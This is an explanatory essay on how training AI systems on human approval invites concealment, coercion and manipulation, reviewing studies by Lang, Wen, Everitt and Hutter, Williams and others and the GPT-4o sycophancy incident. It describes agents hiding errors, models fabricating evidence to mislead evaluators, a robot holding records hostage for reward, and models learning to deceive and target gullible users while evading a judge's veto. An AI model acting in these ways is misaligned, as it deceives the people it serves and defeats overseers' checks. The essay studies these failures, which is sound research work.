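Comparisons between runs carry more information than presses of a single button. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the chance that a person prefers one run to another rises smoothly with how much better it looks, so the size of the difference can be estimated from many comparisons. A person who presses thumbs-up whenever a task seems more likely than not to have succeeded gives the same response at 51% as at 99%.

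This means an agent can earn more thumbs-up by hiding its errors, even when the person knows it hides them. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 60% of the time, and each failure leaves a visible error unless the agent hides it. The person presses thumbs-up if success seems at least 50% likely, and thumbs-down otherwise. If the agent leaves its errors visible, it earns thumbs-up 60% of the time. If it hides every error, the person sees the same clean result each time. A person who knows this still judges each result 60% likely to be a success, so they press thumbs-up every time.

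A threshold of 70% changes this. The informed person still thinks each clean result has a 60% chance of being a success, but now never presses thumbs-up, so an agent that hides everything gets nothing. An agent can do better by hiding only some of its failures. If it hides a share h of them, the chance that a clean result is a real success is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4h)

This stays at 70% or more as long as h is at most about 64%. At that level, clean results make up about 86% of all attempts, and the person presses thumbs-up on all of them.

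| Threshold for thumbs-up | Agent hides nothing | Agent hides every failure | Agent hides the share that pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 100% | 100% (all failures) |
| 70% | 60% | 0% | 86% (about 64% of failures) |
| 90% | 60% | 0% | 67% (one failure in six) |

*Share of attempts that earn thumbs-up from a person who knows exactly how often the agent hides failures.*

Once the threshold is above 60%, the most the agent can earn is 60% divided by the threshold. The agent therefore gains less from hiding errors when the person is stricter, but the gain disappears completely only if the person insists on certainty. A person who doesn't know that errors can be hidden will take every clean result for a success, so the agent can earn 100% at any threshold by hiding every error.

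A rating scale would help the informed person. If they rated each attempt by its chance of success, their average rating would be 60% however many failures the agent hid, because their lower ratings for clean results would exactly offset the missing errors. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the person knows the agent's policy and updates their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, the average apparent return equals the true one. They call these conditions unrealistic. With a thumbs-up button, even a person who meets these conditions can end up rewarding concealment.

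### Misled with everything in view

In the failures described so far, the person could not see the evidence. People can also miss a mistake when the evidence is visible, if they lack the time or skill to find it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such mistakes harder to find.

The researchers used two kinds of task. In the first, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known correct results, so the researchers could check people's judgments against them. They recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes for each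 program and could run it on test cases of their own. The researchers didn't tell anyone whether the output came from a model before or after reinforcement learning.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained models with two reward models. One had learned from human judgments of answers and arguments on this kind of task, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In every case, people approved of the models' output more often after training, but the output was hardly more likely to be correct.

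| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Human judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

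In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up.

The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might start by arguing for one answer and finish by arguing for the other, which showed evaluators that something was wrong. After training, it argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. Its wrong programs often passed all of those tests, whereas the untrained model's typically failed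 the first one.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than the reading results, because the training didn't use people's judgments of the programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. They had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). But a model rewarded for passing simple tests should get better at passing them, even without any human approval.

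Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward explains the misleading answers better than reinforcement learning itself does.

The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had limited time, so the exact figures should not be applied to larger models or to experts with much more time. It is also unclear which way the result would change with scale, since a more capable model might make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

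Better tools might help the evaluator, but one promising tool failed here. Other researchers had trained a detector to spot flawed programs using a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect when the model had been deliberately trained to write such programs. An improved version did little better than chance on the programs in this study.

### Crediting what the person believed they saw

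If the designers knew what the evaluator believed, they could interpret the feedback as a response to that belief, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes. If an evaluator praises the robot hand in front of the ball, and the designers know the evaluator thinks the hand is holding it, the praise is evidence that the evaluator wants the ball held, not that they want a hand in front of it.

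Nobody forms beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid and whether it has a security hole. Each feature has a value to the person. A program's true return is the sum of the values of the features it has, and the person's rating is the sum of the values of the features they *believe* it has. A learning system that knows those beliefs can work out the values from the ratings and then use them to calculate the true return.

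Here is a simplified version of their programming example, with invented ratings. An evaluator gives 2 to a valid program that seems safe and −8 to another valid program in which they spot a security hole. Validity must then be worth 2 and a security hole −10. If the first program also had a hole that the evaluator missed, the system can use these values to correct the program's rating to 2 − 10 = −8.

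The correction depends on the program in which the evaluator spotted the security hole. Without that program, the evaluator's opinion of security holes would never affect a rating, so we couldn't tell from the ratings whether the evaluator loves or hates them. The evaluator doesn't have to catch every problem, but generally has to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

Lang and colleagues had tried a version of this idea in four simulated cases, giving the learning system the simulated person's exact beliefs. Standard training produced the wrong policy in all four. Training that accounted for beliefs produced the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case described above, where CUDA installs successfully half the time. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error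 messages, so the person's feedback could not show whether they valued success more with suppression or without it, and the learned reward still favoured suppression.

Real people's beliefs are much harder to obtain. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided that exact beliefs would have left no ambiguity. Lang and Forré go further and show that the system doesn't need the person's exact concepts. A richer set will do if it can express the same values and beliefs and also leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking the concepts from inside a large AI model, and they sketch three ways to make that model share the evaluator's blind spots:

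- Show it only what the evaluator saw.
- Instruct it to think about the material as a typical human evaluator would.
- Use an earlier, less capable version of it.

Showing the reward model only what the evaluator saw is the most practical of these suggestions. In ordinary training, a reward model may read the full record of a run while the person who rated it saw only part, so the model can learn to reward things the person never knew about. Restricting the model's input during training removes that mismatch, but it does not help when the evaluator sees everything and fails to understand it, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The other two suggestions are meant for such cases, and Lang and Forré call them the most speculative part of their plan. An AI model that can write like a typical evaluator may not represent the evaluator's mistakes internally. They call the whole proposal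 preliminary, and their paper contains no experiments.

The proposal also needs either numerical ratings or data on how often people prefer one run to another, and a remote control provides neither if the owner presses a button only when their reaction passes some threshold. The proposal also changes what the agent is trained to do. This matters because an agent trained to maximise thumbs-up could also use an accurate model of its owner's beliefs, to predict which failures the owner was likely to miss.

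### Whether a pleasing illusion harms anyone

In most of the examples above, something has gone wrong even if the owner is happy with what they see, because the hidden problem has practical consequences. A person who believes that CUDA is installed will find out that it isn't when they try to use it, and a security hole can let in an attacker even if the evaluator was pleased with the program.

The objection is stronger when the owner will never find out. Everitt and Hutter answered it with the experience machine, from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People connected to the machine would float in a tank, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that people would decline to plug in for life, and he inferred that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, including whether they actually write the novel. In the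 same way, an owner may want the house to be clean and not just to look clean.

The inference is open to dispute. People might refuse the machine because they distrust it or are attached to the life they already have, and neither reason shows that reality matters for its own sake. Other people would accept it. Everitt and Hutter's model has no good way to represent them, because it would count a perfect illusion as worthless even to someone who had asked for one.

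But Nozick lets people choose whether to plug into his experience machine, while the robot's owner had no choice. Someone who would gladly plug in could still object to a robot that, without asking, showed them a false view of a clean house instead of cleaning it.

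## Threatening, persuading or changing the person

An owner who sees the whole room and knows exactly what the robot has done can still press the wrong button. The robot may have coerced the owner by giving them a reason to press thumbs-up that has nothing to do with cleaning. It may have persuaded the owner by changing what they believe or remember. Or it may have altered the owner, for example with a drug, so that they press a different button even when they see and believe the same things.

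These routes differ in how easily anyone could discover the false presses. A coerced owner knows the press is false and would admit it if asked out of the robot's hearing. An owner with a false belief would defend the press until somebody showed them the truth. A drugged owner might keep defending it even after being shown the truth.

### The robot with the records

Everitt and Hutter describe a household robot that cannot tamper with its reward signal, because the remote control works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends button presses over an encrypted channel. The robot instead seizes the owner's vinyl records and threatens to break one whenever the owner gives less than the maximum reward. It also breaks records if anyone comes too close or if its charging outlet loses power.

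Suppose the owner loses 1 by giving an unearned thumbs-up, because it rewards a robot that isn't cleaning, and loses 10 if the robot breaks a record. Even an owner who doubts the threat should yield if there is more than a 10% chance that the robot will carry it out. The owner has seen the room correctly, kept the same values and made no error in the calculation, yet the robot receives a reward of 1 for a dirty room.

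The threat works without any of the three red arrows in the causal graph. The robot changes the state of the world by picking up the records, and the owner sees this and gives a thumbs-up under an unchanged reward policy. Fingerprint readers and encryption protect only the last part of that chain.

The best response depends on how long the threat will last. If there are 50 records, an owner who always refuses loses 500, after which the robot has nothing left to break. An owner who always yields loses 1 per press, which reaches 500 in a little over eight minutes at one press a second. Refusing once and then yielding is pointless, since the owner loses 10 to avoid losing 1. The owner should therefore yield if help will arrive within 500 presses and otherwise refuse from the start, provided that the robot can't find something else to threaten.

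### Committing never to yield

The owner could commit in advance to never giving in to threats. Threatening such an owner earns no reward, so a robot that maximises reward would have no reason to do it. But this works only if the robot knows about the commitment and believes it.

A patient robot loses as little reward from a failed threat as from any other failed attempt at tampering. With a discount factor of 0.99 and praise for 80% of honest work, a threat is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 4%, so the robot will make one unless it is at least 96% sure that the owner will refuse. A credible off switch would deter it more easily, but the robot in the scenario guards its power supply as well as the records.

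The robot has no description of the owner's reward policy, so it cannot directly see a commitment to refuse threats. The owner can announce the commitment, but an owner who intended to give in would have the same reason to announce it. Refusing real threats is more convincing, but the owner loses more by doing so. Suppose the robot initially thinks the owner is equally likely to be someone who never yields or someone who has a 50% chance of yielding to each threat and keeps yielding after that. After four refusals, the chance that the next threat will succeed is down to about 3%, which is low enough to stop the robot. If the robot carried out each threat, the owner has lost 40 by then, but would have lost only 4 by giving four unearned presses.

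A sincere commitment not to give in is also hard to keep, because once the robot holds the records, giving in is still less harmful to the owner at each press than refusing. Designers could make giving in impossible by building a remote control that blocks thumbs-up while the robot holds a hostage. The robot could inspect the device and learn that threats are useless. But the designers would have to write a program that recognises hostage-taking in all its forms, which is the kind of work they hoped to avoid by using human-supplied reward.

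### False memories and a euphoric drug

In Everitt and Hutter's example of persuasion, an AI uses subtle cues to make its supervisor falsely remember that it once did something very good and has not yet been rewarded for it. The supervisor presses thumbs-up to make up for the missing reward. A reliable record of the AI's past work might help, but a second camera in the room would not, because the supervisor sees the present correctly.

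Their example of altering the person is the approval drug, which they call "hedonium". In the 2021 version of their later paper, Everitt and Hutter mention a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner placed an electrode in the pleasure centre of rats' brains. The rats became addicted to pressing the button that stimulated it and even forgot to eat and sleep. The rats interfered with their own reward, whereas the agent with the drug interferes with someone else's pleasure to obtain its own reward. Everitt and Hutter also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to get more "likes", but do not claim that this has been shown.

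A chatbot may be able to foster something like dependence in its users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people, in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, users found the relationship-seeking versions less appealing, yet they showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. There was no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

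The researchers chose this behaviour themselves, so the trials do not show that training on human feedback would produce it. They do suggest that the choice of feedback matters. If people press thumbs-up for conversations they enjoy, a model that behaves this way should eventually get fewer of them as its appeal declines, whereas a reward for each return visit could favour it.

### Training on simulated approval

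*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people if its training rewarded positive feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process with the new model.

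They used about 130,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs, theft or violence | Support for the harmful wish | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, talk the user out of the booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
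| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as gambling | A user who goes ahead, enjoys it and rates later replies more highly | To leave out the risks and push the user towards it |
| Politics: a user's question reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too. None of the settings rewarded threats, so the experiments are evidence about persuasion, not coercion.

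Many people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement, while the others were independent and did not. The model received a short profile of each user. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, it learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

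Some made-up ratings show why training favours this. Suppose easily influenced users rate harmful encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while all other users rate the encouragement 2 and the advice 7. If 2% of users are easily influenced, giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 6.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2.14. A model that encourages only the easily influenced users earns the highest average, 7.04, but a developer watching the average would hardly notice the gain of 0.08.

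The model learned to treat users differently even when no profile described them as gullible. In one test, the only difference between the two kinds of user was their favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage those who liked red but not those who liked blue. In another, users had no profile and all began with the same message, so the model could tell the two kinds apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of those with the others.

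Williams and colleagues note that paid raters should be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

### How the attempted fixes fared

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. Those benchmarks were also poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

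They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that turned vetoed conversations into examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but none of the four worked best everywhere.

A veto can backfire, as it did in the booking setting. The judge could see the failed bookings, and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deception. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all, such as by raising doubts about the trip. This is harder to recognise as manipulation, and the judge let much of it through. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline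 ones that remained.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it often justified deceiving users in the same way. A language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, so this doesn't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

### From simulated users to real people

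Williams and colleagues set up their simulated users to reward harmful behaviour. They concede that some of the setup was unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that turn out well, but argue that a small minority of real users giving such feedback would be enough for a model to learn harmful behaviour. Their experiments support the claim that if such users exist and a model can recognise them, training on their feedback can teach the model to exploit them. How many real users are like this is unknown.

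Later studies give reason to be cautious about any result from simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out customer-service tasks that researchers usually give to simulated customers. The simulators were too cooperative, rated the service more favourably than people did, and tended to change course quietly after an error where people would complain. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. A real customer might therefore be more likely than a simulated one to challenge a false claim that a booking had succeeded.

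Simulators are also less accurate for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the simulators represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English worst. This is especially a problem for research on targeting, which depends on how specific groups respond.

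Most of the evidence from real people concerns flattery and warmth, the qualities that made OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 notorious. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. In blind comparisons, these people preferred models trained on the earlier ratings to an ordinary model, whether or not the ordinary model was given instructions describing the user. The training also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

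But the model fitted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's ratings together. This is weak evidence that targeting individuals is harder than it looks in simulation. The evidence is weak because the models learned from old ratings rather than repeated rounds of new ones, and the study measured general preferences, not susceptibility to manipulation.

Meta has trained a model on reactions from actual users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded it for replies likely to receive a heart emoji, as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them. Its tone was more cheerful, and the increase was greatest in emotional uses such as role-play and relationship support. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from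 0.72%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The model learned to exploit this habit, which is much milder than changing users' beliefs.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated audiences to train two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. Real people then compared one trained model's sales pitches with the original model's and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Training had raised that model's rate of false product claims only from 2.28% to 2.60%, so false claims probably don't explain most of the added appeal.

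### When influence is legitimate

Suppose the robot shows its owner the dust under the sofa, and from then on the owner presses thumbs-down whenever the robot skips that spot. Showing the dust changed the owner's later presses, as drugging the owner would, but hardly anyone would object to a robot pointing out dust.

Everitt and Hutter's 2021 paper offers a way to distinguish tampering from other influence when the reward function is written in code. Users assume that certain conditions will hold, and they expect the reward function to match the one they intended if those conditions do hold. An agent tampers with the function if its influence makes one of the conditions fail. For a person with a remote control, the conditions might be that the person is free, sober and not deceived. The threat, the drug and the false memory each violate one of these conditions, while showing the dust violates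 none. The owner still has to decide what the conditions are. It is easy to decide whether they should rule out drugs, but much harder to decide whether they should rule out flattery or an emotional appeal.

Simpler tests each get some cases wrong. Requiring the robot to be truthful would not rule out the threat, since the robot really will break the records. Requiring that the influence would still work if the owner understood it rules out false memories, but threats and drugs can work on people who fully understand them. The owner's later approval also fails as a test, because a drugged owner may approve of the drug. Requiring approval in advance works better, but it would exclude some good teaching, since people can come to value things they once had no wish to learn about.

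Williams and colleagues call the behaviour in their experiments "feedback gaming" because the models exploited weaknesses that users already had. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as a change in someone's preferences. By this standard, the robot with the records is gaming its owner's feedback, while the drug counts as tampering. The distinction concerns how the influence works, not whether it is acceptable, since good teaching can also have deep and lasting effects.

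Experiments on manipulation face the same difficulty. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants talked to language models, some of them pursuing hidden incentives, and participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 percentage points. That average includes participants in two control conditions, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how far people's beliefs and decisions change. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

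Even a robot restricted to legitimate teaching could mislead its owner by choosing what to teach. Suppose the owner presses thumbs-up 80% of the time. Learning about the dust would lower that rate to 70%, and noticing how neatly the robot folds towels would raise it to 85%. A robot that maximises thumbs-up would point out the towels and never mention the dust. Everything it showed the owner would be true, but the owner would end up with too high an opinion of its work.

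## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from chatbot users

Chatbots are probably the largest real use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company that runs the chatbot stores a user's click, pools it with clicks from many other users, and may use the pool to train a later version. In Everitt and Hutter's model, the click would instead reach the chatbot as a reward.

### From a click to a changed model

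Han and colleagues describe how Meta used feedback from users of its AI assistant. Users could add a heart emoji to a message by holding a finger on it. Meta labeled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages had a heart, so the researchers oversampled those until they made up a tenth of a set of one million examples. They then trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict how likely the latest answer was to get a heart, given the conversation so far.

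During reinforcement learning, this predictor scored a much larger model's answers alongside the reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had learned from trained annotators' judgments.

A click doesn't reward the chatbot during the conversation in which it happens. Training only makes similar answers more common in a later version. A chatbot that extorted a thumbs-up from one user, like the robot with the vinyl records, would change one label among a million. A habit spreads only if it gets clicks from many users, or from a group the model can recognise, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users. If the predictor stays fixed during reinforcement learning, it is a preprogrammed reward function, like any other frozen reward model.

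The predictor also estimates whether people will click, which is different from whether they approve. Suppose users like 90% of a chatbot's factual answers and put a heart on one in 1,000 of the answers they like. They like 60% of its goodbyes and put a heart on one in 200 of the goodbyes they like. A factual answer then has a 0.09% chance of getting a heart and a goodbye has a 0.3% chance, so an accurate predictor scores the goodbye more than three times as high.

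### Who clicks

Pooling ratings from many users does not remove the mistakes they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may make the same errors, which checking for agreement among them will not catch. Another source of error is that most chatbot users never click either button, whereas trainers in laboratory studies knew that giving feedback was their job.

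The hearts in Meta's data clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, so a model trained on hearts learns mostly from those conversations, even if people also use it for other things.

The mix of clicks can also change when users' opinions do not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of the chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, looking for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that the chatbot would distort a user's beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. Conversations with this potential became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not determine why. One possible reason is that better models make fewer plain errors, so fewer people click to complain. If 950 of 1,000 clicks concern ordinary tasks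 and the other 50 concern personal crises, halving the number of ordinary clicks raises the share about crises from 5% to 9.5%, even though the number of clicks about crises stays the same.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they liked to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

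Within days, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers.

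An invented example shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for an honest correction than for a flattering answer, while the reward from clicks is 3 points higher for the flattering answer. Training uses a weighted sum of the two.

| Change | Weight on clicks | Main signal's preference for the correction | Combined preference for the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
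| None | 10% | 1 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| More weight on clicks | 20% | 1 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Weaker main signal | 10% | 0.6 | 0.54 − 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Both | 20% | 0.6 | 0.48 − 0.6 = −0.12 |

A developer who tested each change separately would see the correction win both times. Only the combination rewards flattery.

In its accounts, OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI also said that users' saved memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

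Several tests could have caught the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it required before release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it had trained the model partly on clicks of the same kind. The trial could therefore show that the training had worked, but it was a poor way to find out whether clicks were worth training for.

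Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers rather than these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it called often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

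### What Meta measured

Meta's experiment is easier to interpret than the GPT-4o case because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
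|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from the reward model trained on annotators' judgments, not from users. Safety scores fell too. According to the paper's summary, the trained models maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the version that had the 28% gain.

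Hearts are so rare that this gain amounts to about 280 more per million messages. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

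The predictor was also biased against refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when the refusal is right. Filtering such cases out of the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

The predictor's average score did correlate strongly (0.95) with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the model, none of them trained to earn hearts. But those versions had never learned to exploit the predictor, so the correlation is little evidence of how far developers can trust it once they train a model against it.

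A later Meta project gave clicks a smaller role. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers, because data on users' behaviour stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They built predictors for thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but used only those for thumbs-up and continuing, and only to select answers for the training data. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open research question.

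The reward model trained on annotators' comparisons scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, but active users engaged with the twelfth version 2.9% less in the live trial. Nie and colleagues concluded that the twelfth version had overfitted to the reward model, and they now treat any reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

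### Does human feedback cause sycophancy?

Human preference data contain some bias towards agreement. Mrinank Sharma and others found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such a bias worse. In an idealised form of the training,

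new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β·r)

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a user states something false, and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1 and every correction gets 0, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to about 54%, and β = 2 raises it to about 76%. If the untrained model agrees only 1% of the time, β = 1 raises that to 2.7%. A small bias in the rewards can therefore have a large effect, but mostly where the untrained model already gave both kinds of answer fairly often.

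How strongly people prefer each answer also matters. Suppose the model's usual agreeing answer competes with ten possible corrections. 60% of people prefer agreement to each of the first nine, but 99% prefer the tenth, which is unusually clear, to agreement. Although agreement wins nine of the ten comparisons, the standard way of fitting a reward model gives the corrections a higher average reward than agreement, because the strong preference for the tenth correction raises their average more than the nine weak preferences for agreement lower it.

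Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. Having a model write several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

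Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, are more doubtful that preference data are to blame. They point out that agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the answer needs a caveat. They examined three sets of human comparisons, using a language model as the grader. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

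| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The gaps were often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. But even a weak preference may be harmful, since hard training can magnify it.

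The 23.4-point gap is the most worrying figure for thumbs data because Chatbot Arena's voters, like people who click a thumb in a chatbot, are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, since people who share a misconception will favour answers that repeat it. The table only partly supports this conjecture, because Chatbot Arena has the largest gap for invalid moral claims but not overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

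All three consist of comparisons, though, not clicks on single answers. *Who's in Charge?* has evidence from clicks. Conversations with disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation, as did those where users had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its moral judgments in a way that did not reflect their own values, and many of those users had said they regretted it. People seem to rate harmful conversations favorably unless they notice the harm. However, the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

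The researchers also tested a standard preference model, a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. The preference model therefore did not favor such answers, as users apparently did, but it did not make them less common.

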